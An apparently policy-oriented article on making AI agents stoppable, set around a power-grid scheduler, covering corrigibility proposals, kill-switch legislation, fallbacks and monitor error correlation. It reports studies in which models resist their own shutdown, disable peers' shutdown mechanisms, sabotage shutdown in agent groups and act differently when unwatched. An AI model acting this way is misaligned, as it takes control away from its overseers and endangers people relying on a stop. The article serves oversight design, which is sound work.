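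Thorstad objects that a longer run is often worth having. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, a perfectly neutral agent averages 50.5 coins while an ordinary one collects 100. He calls this loss a safety tax and notes that it can grow without limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from the number of coins an agent can expect to collect.

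The loss in usefulness might be acceptable for agents on the electricity grid, since people decide how long the agents run and engineers keep the servers working. It would be greater for a remote robot that has to recharge its own battery. Success at collecting coins in a small gridworld is also limited evidence about an agent that trades electricity.

### Giving the stop absolute priority

Another option is to make the agent rank obeying a stop order above any number of tasks. Benavoli and colleagues show that a large bonus for obeying isn't sufficient, because enough tasks will outweigh a bonus of any size. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task that the agent could finish by ignoring the order is worth 30. With three tasks left, obeying is better (100 compared with 90), but with four, ignoring the order is better (120 compared with 100).

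An infinite bonus creates a different problem. Infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so an agent that was already obeying would have no reason to prefer a good schedule to a bad one.

Their solution, called lexical priority, is to keep two scores and use the second only when the first scores are equal. The first score records whether the agent is doing what the latest order requires, which means shutting down if told to and otherwise staying on. The second records how well it does its task. No number of tasks can then outweigh a stop order, and the agent has no reason to shut itself down unless told to.

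Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build the approach into a real system. A language model doesn't have two separate scores that a programmer can rank. They also assume that the surrounding equipment can reach a safe state after the stop, as an aircraft can when a qualified pilot is there to take over from the autopilot. On a power grid, an agent that always obeys a stop command could cause a blackout by stopping when no human schedulers are available.

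The proposal also assumes that a stop order has been issued. An agent could put every stop order first and still persuade the keyholders not to issue one. If the priority were extended to keeping the keyholders well informed, a strict rule would favour any improvement in their information, however small, over all the scheduling work, and their information can always be slightly better. Benavoli and colleagues mention a similar problem with a rule against killing, which might forbid a robot to drive at all because every journey carries some risk.

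*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) combines five goals in order of priority and proves that, on average, people benefit from the resulting agent. The proof requires an overseer who shuts the agent down whenever its expected value becomes negative, and a limit on how far the learned goals depart from the intended ones. A company would have to establish that both conditions hold, and the first fails if the keyholders are asleep when the agent needs to be shut down.

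### A system whose main goal is its own shutdown

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. The system would do useful work while it was too weak to reach its off switch, but if it became capable enough to be dangerous, it would use its abilities to turn itself off.

He puts the system inside two sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what it can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Any ability that would worry the developers should offer a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it. If the system gained unrestricted web access, visiting that page would be the easiest way to achieve its main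 goal of being shut down.

A system that couldn't reach the button might instead do something harmful so that people would shut it down, as in the last row of the indifference table. Goldstein and Robinson made a similar proposal earlier, in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), and argue that this objection is not so serious. Conitzer's easy button reduces the incentive to do harm but doesn't remove it. He also worries that, before shutting down, a system might make sure it stayed off, for example by creating other AI systems to guard against a restart.

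To show how much the idea depends on, Conitzer gives an informal proof that it would prevent developers from creating dangerous systems. The proof has four assumptions:

1. Every dangerous set of abilities is preceded by a weaker set that is enough to reach the button.
2. Developers test a system at that intermediate level before they build a stronger one.
3. The system presses the button immediately.
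4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions strong. The fourth looks especially doubtful for a commercial product, because a developer whose system keeps switching itself off would be tempted to make the button harder to reach.

Conitzer also considers a system that works well for years, until people depend on it, and then finds a way to shut itself down. The design is therefore a poor fit for the grid, where the agents might shut themselves down on the coldest evening of the year. It is better suited to testing new models, because a laboratory can tolerate an unexpected stop and would learn something from it.

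### What happened when researchers tested shutdown

Researchers have also measured how existing models respond to being shut down. Thorstad describes the most comprehensive of these studies, by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that moving on to the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

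OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers then added instructions to the user prompt, the message that sets the task:

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time, o3 2% and Grok 4 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time |
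| Put shutdown above every other instruction | Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time |

The position of the instruction mattered too. Benavoli and colleagues report that most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that is supposed to take precedence over the user's, and developers normally put their most important rules there. A company can't assume that a stop rule works best in the system prompt, so it should test the exact wording and position it intends to use.

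The newer models in the ShutdownMod tests usually stopped when asked, but those tests used different tasks, so the rates can't be compared directly.

### Does the evidence show that shutdown is difficult?

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will. He disputes the further claim, which he calls catastrophic shutdown difficulty, that it is hard to build competent agents that would stop when asked in cases where continuing would cause an existential catastrophe.

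He gives four reasons why the maths experiments don't establish this. Carrying on with a maths problem harms nobody, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would do if continuing were disastrous. The results also come from one study of one task. Most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4. And in follow-up work at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that the shutdown was to replace them with a more capable system.

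Thorstad also questions the theoretical arguments. He argues that staying on helps with many individual goals, but an agent may have several, including respect for people's wishes, and a catastrophe would ruin many of them. He criticises a model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in which training places no constraint on what an agent does in unfamiliar situations. He argues that a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises related theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that how an agent would behave under most possible goals is weak evidence of how it will behave under the goals it actually has.

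These are good reasons not to treat the maths experiments as evidence of a coming catastrophe. But a company that runs a power grid needs to worry about much smaller failures. If an agent independently had a 2% chance of resisting each stop, which was Grok 4's rate under the strongest instruction, it would have a 64% chance of resisting at least one stop in fifty.

The DeepMind result also suggests an easy improvement. The grid company can write its stop orders in advance, including the reason for stopping and the exact steps for complying. This would remove resistance caused by confusion, but it might not help with an agent that understands the order and has a reason to avoid it.

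### What training can add to outside enforcement

An agent trained to cooperate with shutdown can help in ways that a gateway can't. It can report a broken safety control, list its sub-agents and finish a half-completed trade. It can also refrain from misleading the keyholders, whereas a gateway that checks instructions to power stations doesn't stop the agent from sending a persuasive message to the shift supervisor.

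The grid company could issue stop orders during training, at different times and for different reasons, and score the agents on whether they hand over their work properly. It could also measure savings only over the time the agents were allowed to run, so that a stop doesn't count as lost savings. Some drills should give the agents a chance to hide a fault or talk a keyholder out of a stop, because a drill that only tests whether they obey stop orders would miss both.

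An agent that passes every drill may still behave differently once deployed. Conitzer warns that training can produce a system that appears to have the right goal but pursues it only under the conditions tested. The proofs described above don't rule this out, because they all assume that the agent has the goal its designers intended, and nobody can yet check that by inspecting a large model.

Training and enforcement both reduce failed stops, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the gateway and the other outside controls fail in 1% of stops when the agents cooperate and in 20% when they resist. If the agents resist one stop in five, 4.8% of stops fail (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%). Training that reduces resistance to one stop in fifty lowers this to about 1.4%. Even perfect training would leave the 1%, which comes from causes such as broken equipment. With agents that resist one stop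 in fifty, halving the controls' failure rates to 0.5% and 10% lowers the total to about 0.7%.

If the agent has a 2% chance of resisting and shutdown fails 20% of the time when it does, one stop in 250 would fail because of resistance. Using the 1% failure rate instead would give one in 5,000, but that rate applies to cooperative agents, and an agent that resists may also attack the controls.

The company should therefore set up its outside controls as if training had failed, and the keyholders should read the agents' explanation of an alarm only after the pause has taken effect.

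## Provide backups: fallback services and independent AI assistants

A keyholder may be nearly certain that the agents are misbehaving and still hesitate to pause them, because doing so could leave the region short of electricity. A hospital that relied on AI to set drug doses would face the same problem. Dependence on a system can therefore be enough to block its shutdown. Perez quotes the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who warns that shutting down an agent may be "costly or impractical" when the stakes are high.

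Fear of blame adds to the hesitation, because a blackout caused by a shutdown is easier to see than an accident the shutdown prevented. Perez uses the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system without controlling it. A keyholder with no backup for the agents is in much the same position.

A fallback is a simpler system or manual procedure that takes over essential work after a stop. It makes stopping cheaper, so keyholders can act on weaker evidence. Suppose a stop costs C whether or not the alarm was real, and prevents harm H if it was. Stopping is worthwhile on average if the chance p that the alarm is real satisfies

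$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

The table assumes that a real fault on the grid would do $50 million of harm.

| What takes over from the agents | Cost of stopping | How likely the alarm must be to justify a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so a blackout is likely | $40 million | Over 80% |
| Human schedulers | $2 million | Over 4% |
| A standby system that is already running | $50,000 | Over 0.1% |

A single alarm from the monitor in the earlier example has about an 8% chance of being real. That is high enough to justify a stop if human schedulers are ready to take over, but far too low if nobody can.

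### The safe-fallback proposal

A proposal known as safe fallback would require AI developers to prepare a weaker but more trustworthy replacement model before an emergency. Suppose a company uses a developer's newest model to watch for cyberattacks, and the developer receives credible reports that copies of the model are planning an attack together. The developer would immediately redirect the company's requests to an older model, rewriting them in the format that model handles best. The company would call in human security staff to watch more closely. The newest model would return to service after engineers had found and fixed the cause.

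The technique for switching models already exists. According to Perez, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers (programs that sort requests by subject) that diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A developer could divert every request the same way, but it would need enough spare chips to run the weaker model for all its customers at once.

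Ordinary faults can require a fallback too. In early 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 began to produce nonsense, and the company took about seven hours to fix it. The grid agents would miss 84 schedules in that time.

The case for making fallbacks compulsory is that developers would otherwise probably spend too little on replacements they hope never to use. A developer keeps the profit from running its model, while much of the harm from a catastrophe falls on other people.

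A weaker fallback model makes different decisions from the one it replaces, and customers have to test it on each task they plan to give it. Supporters of safe fallback cite hospitals as a precedent because they already have to keep backup power. But a hospital generator supplies the same electricity as the mains, so the equipment in an operating theatre works as before.

| Fallback | Main advantage | Main weakness |
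|---|---|---|
| Hospital generator | Replaces the mains within seconds | Runs only as long as its fuel lasts |
| Weaker AI model | Can handle a similar volume of work | May share the stronger model's flaws |
| Conventional software | Engineers can inspect its rules | Copes badly with situations nobody foresaw |
| Manual operation | Does not depend on any AI system | Slow, and people lose the skill |

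A weaker model from the same developer may fall for the same malicious prompt that corrupted the stronger one. If developers came to distrust every model they had built in the past five years, the last trusted one might be too old to do the job. Perez favours fallbacks that do not depend on AI. But no manual substitute is large enough for a service that answers millions of people a day, so a weaker model may be the only practical choice there. The grid company can follow Perez's advice because it still has human schedulers and their older software.

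If a customer uses another AI model as its fallback, that model should come from a different developer. Otherwise the customer could lose both models at once if the developer had to withdraw them, as Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Hot and cold standby

A cold standby is installed but switched off, so staff have to start it and load current data before it can take over. A hot standby runs alongside the agents and produces schedules that nobody uses until the agents stop.

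The choice depends on how long the safe state lasts. After a pause, the power stations hold their present output, and small automatic reserves absorb changes in demand. Suppose the reserves can cover a change of 200 MW. If demand is rising by 20 MW every five minutes, they last fifty minutes, and a cold standby that takes forty minutes to start will be ready in time. On a winter evening, when demand rises by 40 MW every five minutes, the reserves last only twenty-five minutes, and the same standby would be ready fifteen minutes too late.

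Suppose a hot standby costs $200 an hour to run, or about $1.75 million a year. If demand rises steeply for only four hours a day, the company could keep the standby hot for those hours and cold for the rest, which would cost $292,000 a year. If there is one stop a year, at a random hour, it has a one in six chance of falling in those four hours. If a late standby would then cause a $40 million blackout, the hot standby avoids an average of about $6.7 million a year in blackout losses.

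A hot standby that reads the same meters as the agents will make the same mistake when a meter is faulty, so it needs its own measurements. It also shouldn't receive software updates on the same day as the agents, because a bad update would disable both.

### What the fallback takes over

A fallback can offer a reduced service. If a human scheduler can handle sixty instructions an hour, matching the agents' 360 would take six people. But if each of the thirty stations gets an instruction every half hour instead of every five minutes, the total falls to sixty an hour, which one person can handle. The company would also stop taking on new trades and keep more power stations running in reserve. Electricity would cost more, but homes and hospitals would still have it.

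Whoever takes over needs to know the current state of the grid. The company should get this information directly from its sources: output figures from the power stations, trade records from the trading platform, and lists of lines under repair from the maintenance crews. The 150 MW sale in the earlier example would appear in the trading platform's records even if the agents' records omitted it.

The agents' plans and notes are less safe to hand over. A fallback model that reads its predecessor's notes could pick up credentials or instructions from them, much as some of OpenAI's agents picked up signing material that earlier agents had left behind. Investigators should keep the notes, but the fallback should not read them.

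### How long the fallback must last

Confirming that the agents have stopped takes three days on the grid company's timetable, which sets no deadline for a restart. Real stops have lasted much longer. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and released it worldwide again nineteen days later, and the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for twenty months.

A long stop therefore needs more staff than a one-night stop. Suppose manual scheduling takes two desks, one for the schedules and one for trades and telephone calls. Four people working twelve-hour shifts can keep both desks open day and night, but only if they work every day. The two desks need 336 hours of work a week, which takes at least nine people working forty hours each.

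Those people also have to stay in practice. Perez notes that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. A scheduler who has spent two years only watching the agents may be slow to take over, so the company could have each scheduler plan one shift a month by hand. It could also regularly estimate how many days it could run without the agents. If that number keeps falling, the agents are becoming harder to stop, even though nobody has decided on this.

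### Desalination: harm that continues after a stop

Even a stop that works immediately can come too late for the services the AI system has damaged. In a scenario from Perez, an agent that controls a country's energy allocation diverts electricity to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the country's drinking water. Someone halts the agent, but the population has no other supply during the days the plants take to recover. Perez says the scenario is not completely hypothetical, and cites a bloom of cyanobacteria that caused shutdowns in early September 2026.

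Another energy scheduler would be little help here, because the country is now short of water. Suppose it uses 1 million cubic metres a day, of which the plants supply 800,000. They produce nothing on the first day after the stop, then regain a fifth of their normal output each day until they are back to normal on the sixth. The country loses 2.4 million cubic metres of supply, so it would need that much in storage to avoid rationing. If people halved their use, supply would fall short only on the first two days, and a reserve of 440,000 cubic metres, less than half a day's normal use, would cover the gap.

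The grid needs a similar reserve in case the agents cause a blackout before anyone stops them. Many power stations need electricity from the grid to start up, so the company must have some that can start without it.

### What an independent AI assistant could do

A second AI system could also help with the shutdown itself by watching the meters for danger, comparing records to check an alarm, carrying out the steps, or explaining the evidence to keyholders. AI can do this kind of work quickly, as it did in Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its systems.

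An assistant that fails whenever the agents fail adds little, so the company should keep the two separate in several respects.

| What should differ | What could go wrong if the two share it |
|---|---|
| Developer | One faulty update or withdrawal affects both |
| Training | Both have learned to overlook the same danger |
| Infrastructure | One power or network failure stops both |
| Credentials | An agent that obtains the assistant's login can silence it |
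| Measurements | One broken meter misleads both |

Suppose the assistant and another checker each miss 10% of real alarms. If their misses are independent, both miss the same alarm 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If instead 30% of each checker's misses have a cause that makes both miss, they miss together 3% of the time from the shared cause (0.3 × 0.1) and about 0.5% by coincidence (0.07 × 0.07), for a total of about 3.5%. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

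| Checkers | Share of real alarms that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One AI checker | 10% |
| Two, independent | 1% |
| Two, with 30% of misses from a shared cause | 3.5% |
| Three, with 30% of misses from a shared cause | 3.0% |
| Two, with 10% of misses from a shared cause | 1.8% |
| One AI checker and an independent meter alarm that misses 20% | 2% |

Adding a third similar checker hardly helps. The company would do better to replace one of the two existing checkers with something less similar, even a simple meter alarm that misses twice as many faults.

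### How independent are different AI models?

AI models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models share a developer or a base architecture. Errors are also more correlated among models that are individually accurate. A company that buys the two best models may therefore get two that fail on the same cases.

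Researchers have measured the effect in panels of AI judges, which are models that assess text or other models' answers. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between ten judges, making the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate leading models, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 between nine judges, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 or so test items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

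Adding judges to the panel has limited value because, under the formula, a panel can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent judges. That limit is about 4.8 at a correlation of 0.21 and about 2.6 at 0.39. If two checkers each miss 10% of alarms, both would miss the same alarm 2.9% of the time at the lower correlation and 4.5% at the higher one. The invented figure of 3.5% falls within this range, so it is realistic for AI judges.

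Using a different type of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The study tested only two decision models and could not determine what caused the shared errors.

Judging text is a different task from spotting an overloaded line, so the grid company would have to run its own checkers on past and simulated faults to measure how correlated their errors are. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples like these to choose a voting method before applying it to new data, because errors shared by most judges call for a different method from errors concentrated in a few.

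### AI systems that protect other AI systems

An assistant might also deliberately interfere with a stop because the stop would shut down another AI system. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California tested for this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that the researchers gave seven models jobs at a fictional AI company. Each model had to grade another model or manage the files that stored it, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions did not mention protecting the other model.

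The researchers also varied the history between the two models. According to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, the record of their past work gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. All seven models sometimes interfered, even on behalf of peers they had worked with badly, and did so more for trusted peers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would shut a peer down, calling them unethical. Having a peer also changed how some models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without.

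The replication tested five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and trust score, according to its main text. It confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. Potter's team also got different figures when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how that model behaves now.

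Four of the models also took a version of the test in which a human employee would lose their job, and they protected the human about as much as they protected an AI peer. This counts against the idea that AI systems are loyal to their own kind, but an assistant that protects an agent out of a general reluctance to harm others still blocks the shutdown.

Neither team knows the cause. Potter's team suggests it could be role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm, or a real motive to preserve others. Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the task, and that the resistance almost disappeared without that language. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language, so it can't explain these results.

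The replication also tested one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training. The total rate of interference hardly changed, but the model became less likely to move a peer's files and more likely to behave differently when it thought nobody was watching. An assistant that passes a test for one kind of interference could therefore fail a test for another.

*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Knecht and colleagues, September 2026), by researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, studied groups of agents. Groups across 17 models sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control runs, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which cites Golem.de. The researchers had only asked the agents to explore their surroundings, so the shutdown would not have interrupted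 an assigned task.

| Change in the test | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|
| More agents | Increased it |
| A shutdown that seemed more final | Increased it |
| An explicit ban on interfering | Reduced it but did not eliminate it |
| An unfamiliar agent facing shutdown | Reduced it |
| A description of shutdown as routine | Reduced it considerably |
| An unrelated task for the agents | Almost eliminated it |
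| A task that itself triggered the shutdown | Increased it again |

The 38.3% figure comes from agents with nothing to do but explore, so it does not estimate how often a grid assistant with a fixed job would interfere. The differences between conditions are more useful for design. The company should choose an assistant that has never worked with the agents and give it no way to exchange messages with them. It should describe a pause, accurately, as a routine event that keeps the agents' memory. The last row gives a reason not to let an AI assistant carry out a shutdown, because that task would itself trigger the stop. A short conventional program can close the gateway and clear the stations' instructions just as quickly.

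### How much authority to give the assistant

An assistant could raise an alarm, trigger a pause, count towards a quorum or hold a veto. Raising an alarm is the least risky of these. If the alarm is false, the shift supervisor spends a few minutes checking a meter. If the assistant misses a real emergency, the company is no worse off than without it, as long as nobody treats the lack of an alarm as proof that all is well.

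Letting the monitor trigger a pause saves time, and other machines already have this kind of authority. Perez notes that certified flight-control systems can take control from the crew. On the earlier figures, the monitor would raise about nine false alarms a year, which would cost about $440,000 at $50,000 for each pause. If an automatic pause takes effect five minutes sooner than one that waits for a person, it saves about $660,000 a year, because real faults cost $10 million an hour and the monitor catches 0.79 of them a year on average. The saving is larger than the cost only because a fallback makes pauses cheap. If each pause cost $2 million, the false alarms would cost $17.5 million a year.

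Giving the assistant a vote on shutdown would help most at night. If each of the five keyholders responds with probability 0.6, at least two approve 91% of the time. A sixth vote from an assistant that supports 90% of needed shutdowns raises this to 98%. But each false alarm from the assistant would supply one of the two votes needed, so a single mistaken or corrupt keyholder could complete the shutdown. Someone who could fool the assistant would also need only one human accomplice. Since any keyholder can already pause the agents alone, the extra vote isn't worth this risk.

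Giving the assistant a veto would be worse. Under normal conditions, when each of the five keyholders responds with probability 0.9, they approve a needed shutdown 99.95% of the time. If an assistant could overrule them and wrongly rejected 10% of needed shutdowns, the rate would drop to 90%. If it blocked needed shutdowns as often as the agents in the Stuttgart and Oxford study sabotaged a shutdown, the rate would drop to 62%.

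Advice to keyholders can have the same effect as a veto. Perez describes how overseers may defer to a machine even when it is wrong, so a confident summary that the meter is probably broken could stop a keyholder from acting. The control room should show keyholders the readings before the assistant's opinion, and the assistant should name the readings that support its opinion. Some keyholders will make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because a machine gave it, and seeing the readings helps with that too.

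### Backups for the grid agents

The grid company could therefore keep its conventional scheduling software on hot standby during the hours when demand rises steeply, and train nine people to work from it. The assistant would run on its own computer in the control room and use a different developer's model and a second set of meters. It could read those meters and the trading platform's records but send only alarms. It would not read text written by the agents, because the agents could use that text to mislead it.

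An alarm from the assistant alone would start the company's usual two-minute check. If a conventional meter alarm sounded as well, the gateway would pause the agents at once. The assistant could never cancel an alarm, and it could never approve or delay a shutdown.

In the overload example, the line carries 470 MW at the start and gains 10 MW every five minutes. Suppose the assistant and the meter alarm both report the fault after three minutes. The gateway closes, and the steps up to clearing the stations' instructions take just over eight minutes more. By then the line carries 490 MW, 10 MW below its limit. The standby software takes over within a minute using the stations' own readings, moves load off the line and starts issuing half-hour schedules. That leaves a human scheduler about eighteen minutes to buy back the 150 MW that the agents sold or find a station to generate it.

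## Settle when a government may order a stop

The grid company's backups let it stop its own agents safely. But a government could order the model's developer to switch the model off, and the control room might find out only when new schedules stopped arriving. In June 2026, the US government gave a developer an order that had the effect of switching a model off. Members of Congress and California's governor have since proposed laws to give officials a standing power to stop dangerous models.

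### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also supplied Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers through a programme run with the government. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the company received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. In it, he told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the suspension covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

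Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. It had no means of sorting users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't mention. Its less powerful models stayed available.

The government based the order on a demonstrated bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. It published neither the letter nor a specific finding about the danger to national security. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company suggested the order might result from a "misunderstanding". Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded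 in technical facts".

The models became available again in stages. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The company redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

### Authority, evidence, precision and restart

The Commerce Department used export-control law, which restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of its kind. An executive order issued a week earlier had covered the risks of advanced models but did not specify who could halt one. The same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request. Perez traces that request to voluntary agreements. Officials influenced two releases within weeks, although Congress had given nobody a specific power to stop an AI model.

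The choice of law probably explains the order's odd scope. Barring foreigners would still have let Americans use the bypass, which works for anyone who knows it. A better-aimed order would have covered the bypass itself, but Anthropic needed more than two weeks to train and deploy the classifier that blocked it. Withdrawing the model from everyone may have been the only effective measure if the danger was serious and immediate, but otherwise many customers lost a service for little benefit.

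Outsiders can't tell which of these is true, because the government didn't publish its evidence. The ninety-minute deadline also left Anthropic no realistic chance to contest the order before complying. Such a short deadline is reasonable when an attack is under way, but harder to justify when all that's known is that one is possible.

The restart had a clearer basis because the developer fixed a specific fault before the public model returned. Perez calls this a structured reopening, and existing laws on stopping AI have almost no provisions for it.

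### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917, would create a specific power. It covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or one that incorporates it.
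- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition may leave a gap for new models. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025 because it didn't exist, so Anthropic would be covered in 2026 only if revenue from its earlier models counted. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the law's enactment and every year after, and could use those updates to close the gap.

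Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to a backup, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

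The government could order a stop only after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
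- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

None of these describes the bypass of June 2026, so the bill would not have authorised that order. Requiring an incident first prevents orders based on speculation, but it could also make officials wait for the harm they want to prevent. The threshold for concealment is very low. An agent that hid a trivial mistake from a monitor would meet it, and then only the requirement that the government respond proportionately would protect the developer from an excessive order.

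The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could matter in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which suggests the exclusion would end once the agents escaped. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue the test was still running. Congress could settle this by stating that the exclusion ends when a system acts on computers outside the test.

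### Orders, appeals and fines

The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom would have a veto. The developer would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that officials would get no direct access to the developer's servers.

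The developer would have to notify users where practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. Officials would then check this by audit, inspection or other technical review, and report to Congress. The EU's rules lack such confirmation. However, the bill has no test for when an order should end.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would fail, so a company that used its full 48 hours could wait a week for an outcome. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, though the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

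Disobeying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. But a company earning $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop. The Attorney General could also sue, and a large company would find it harder to treat a court order as a business expense.

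### Leaving the switch with the company

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul blocked the request by objecting. Paul feared that an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis.

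A clinic would not meet the revenue and computing thresholds in Lieu's bill, which partly addresses this objection, but it could still lose its software if the developer of the underlying model had to stop. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*.

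The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the government act earlier than Lieu's bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act on a dangerous training run before anyone was harmed, but would have to rely on a forecast, which is easier to get wrong or abuse than a finding about past events.

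Congress had enacted none of these bills when Perez completed his article on 4 October. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists H.R. 9917 as in committee. Paul's objection ended only Kennedy's attempt at a quick vote, so the Senate could still take up Kennedy's bill in the ordinary way.

### California's order and recommendations

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order telling state agencies to study how developers could be persuaded or required to build an emergency stop. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists the four advisers he appointed, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former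 acting director of the White House science office.

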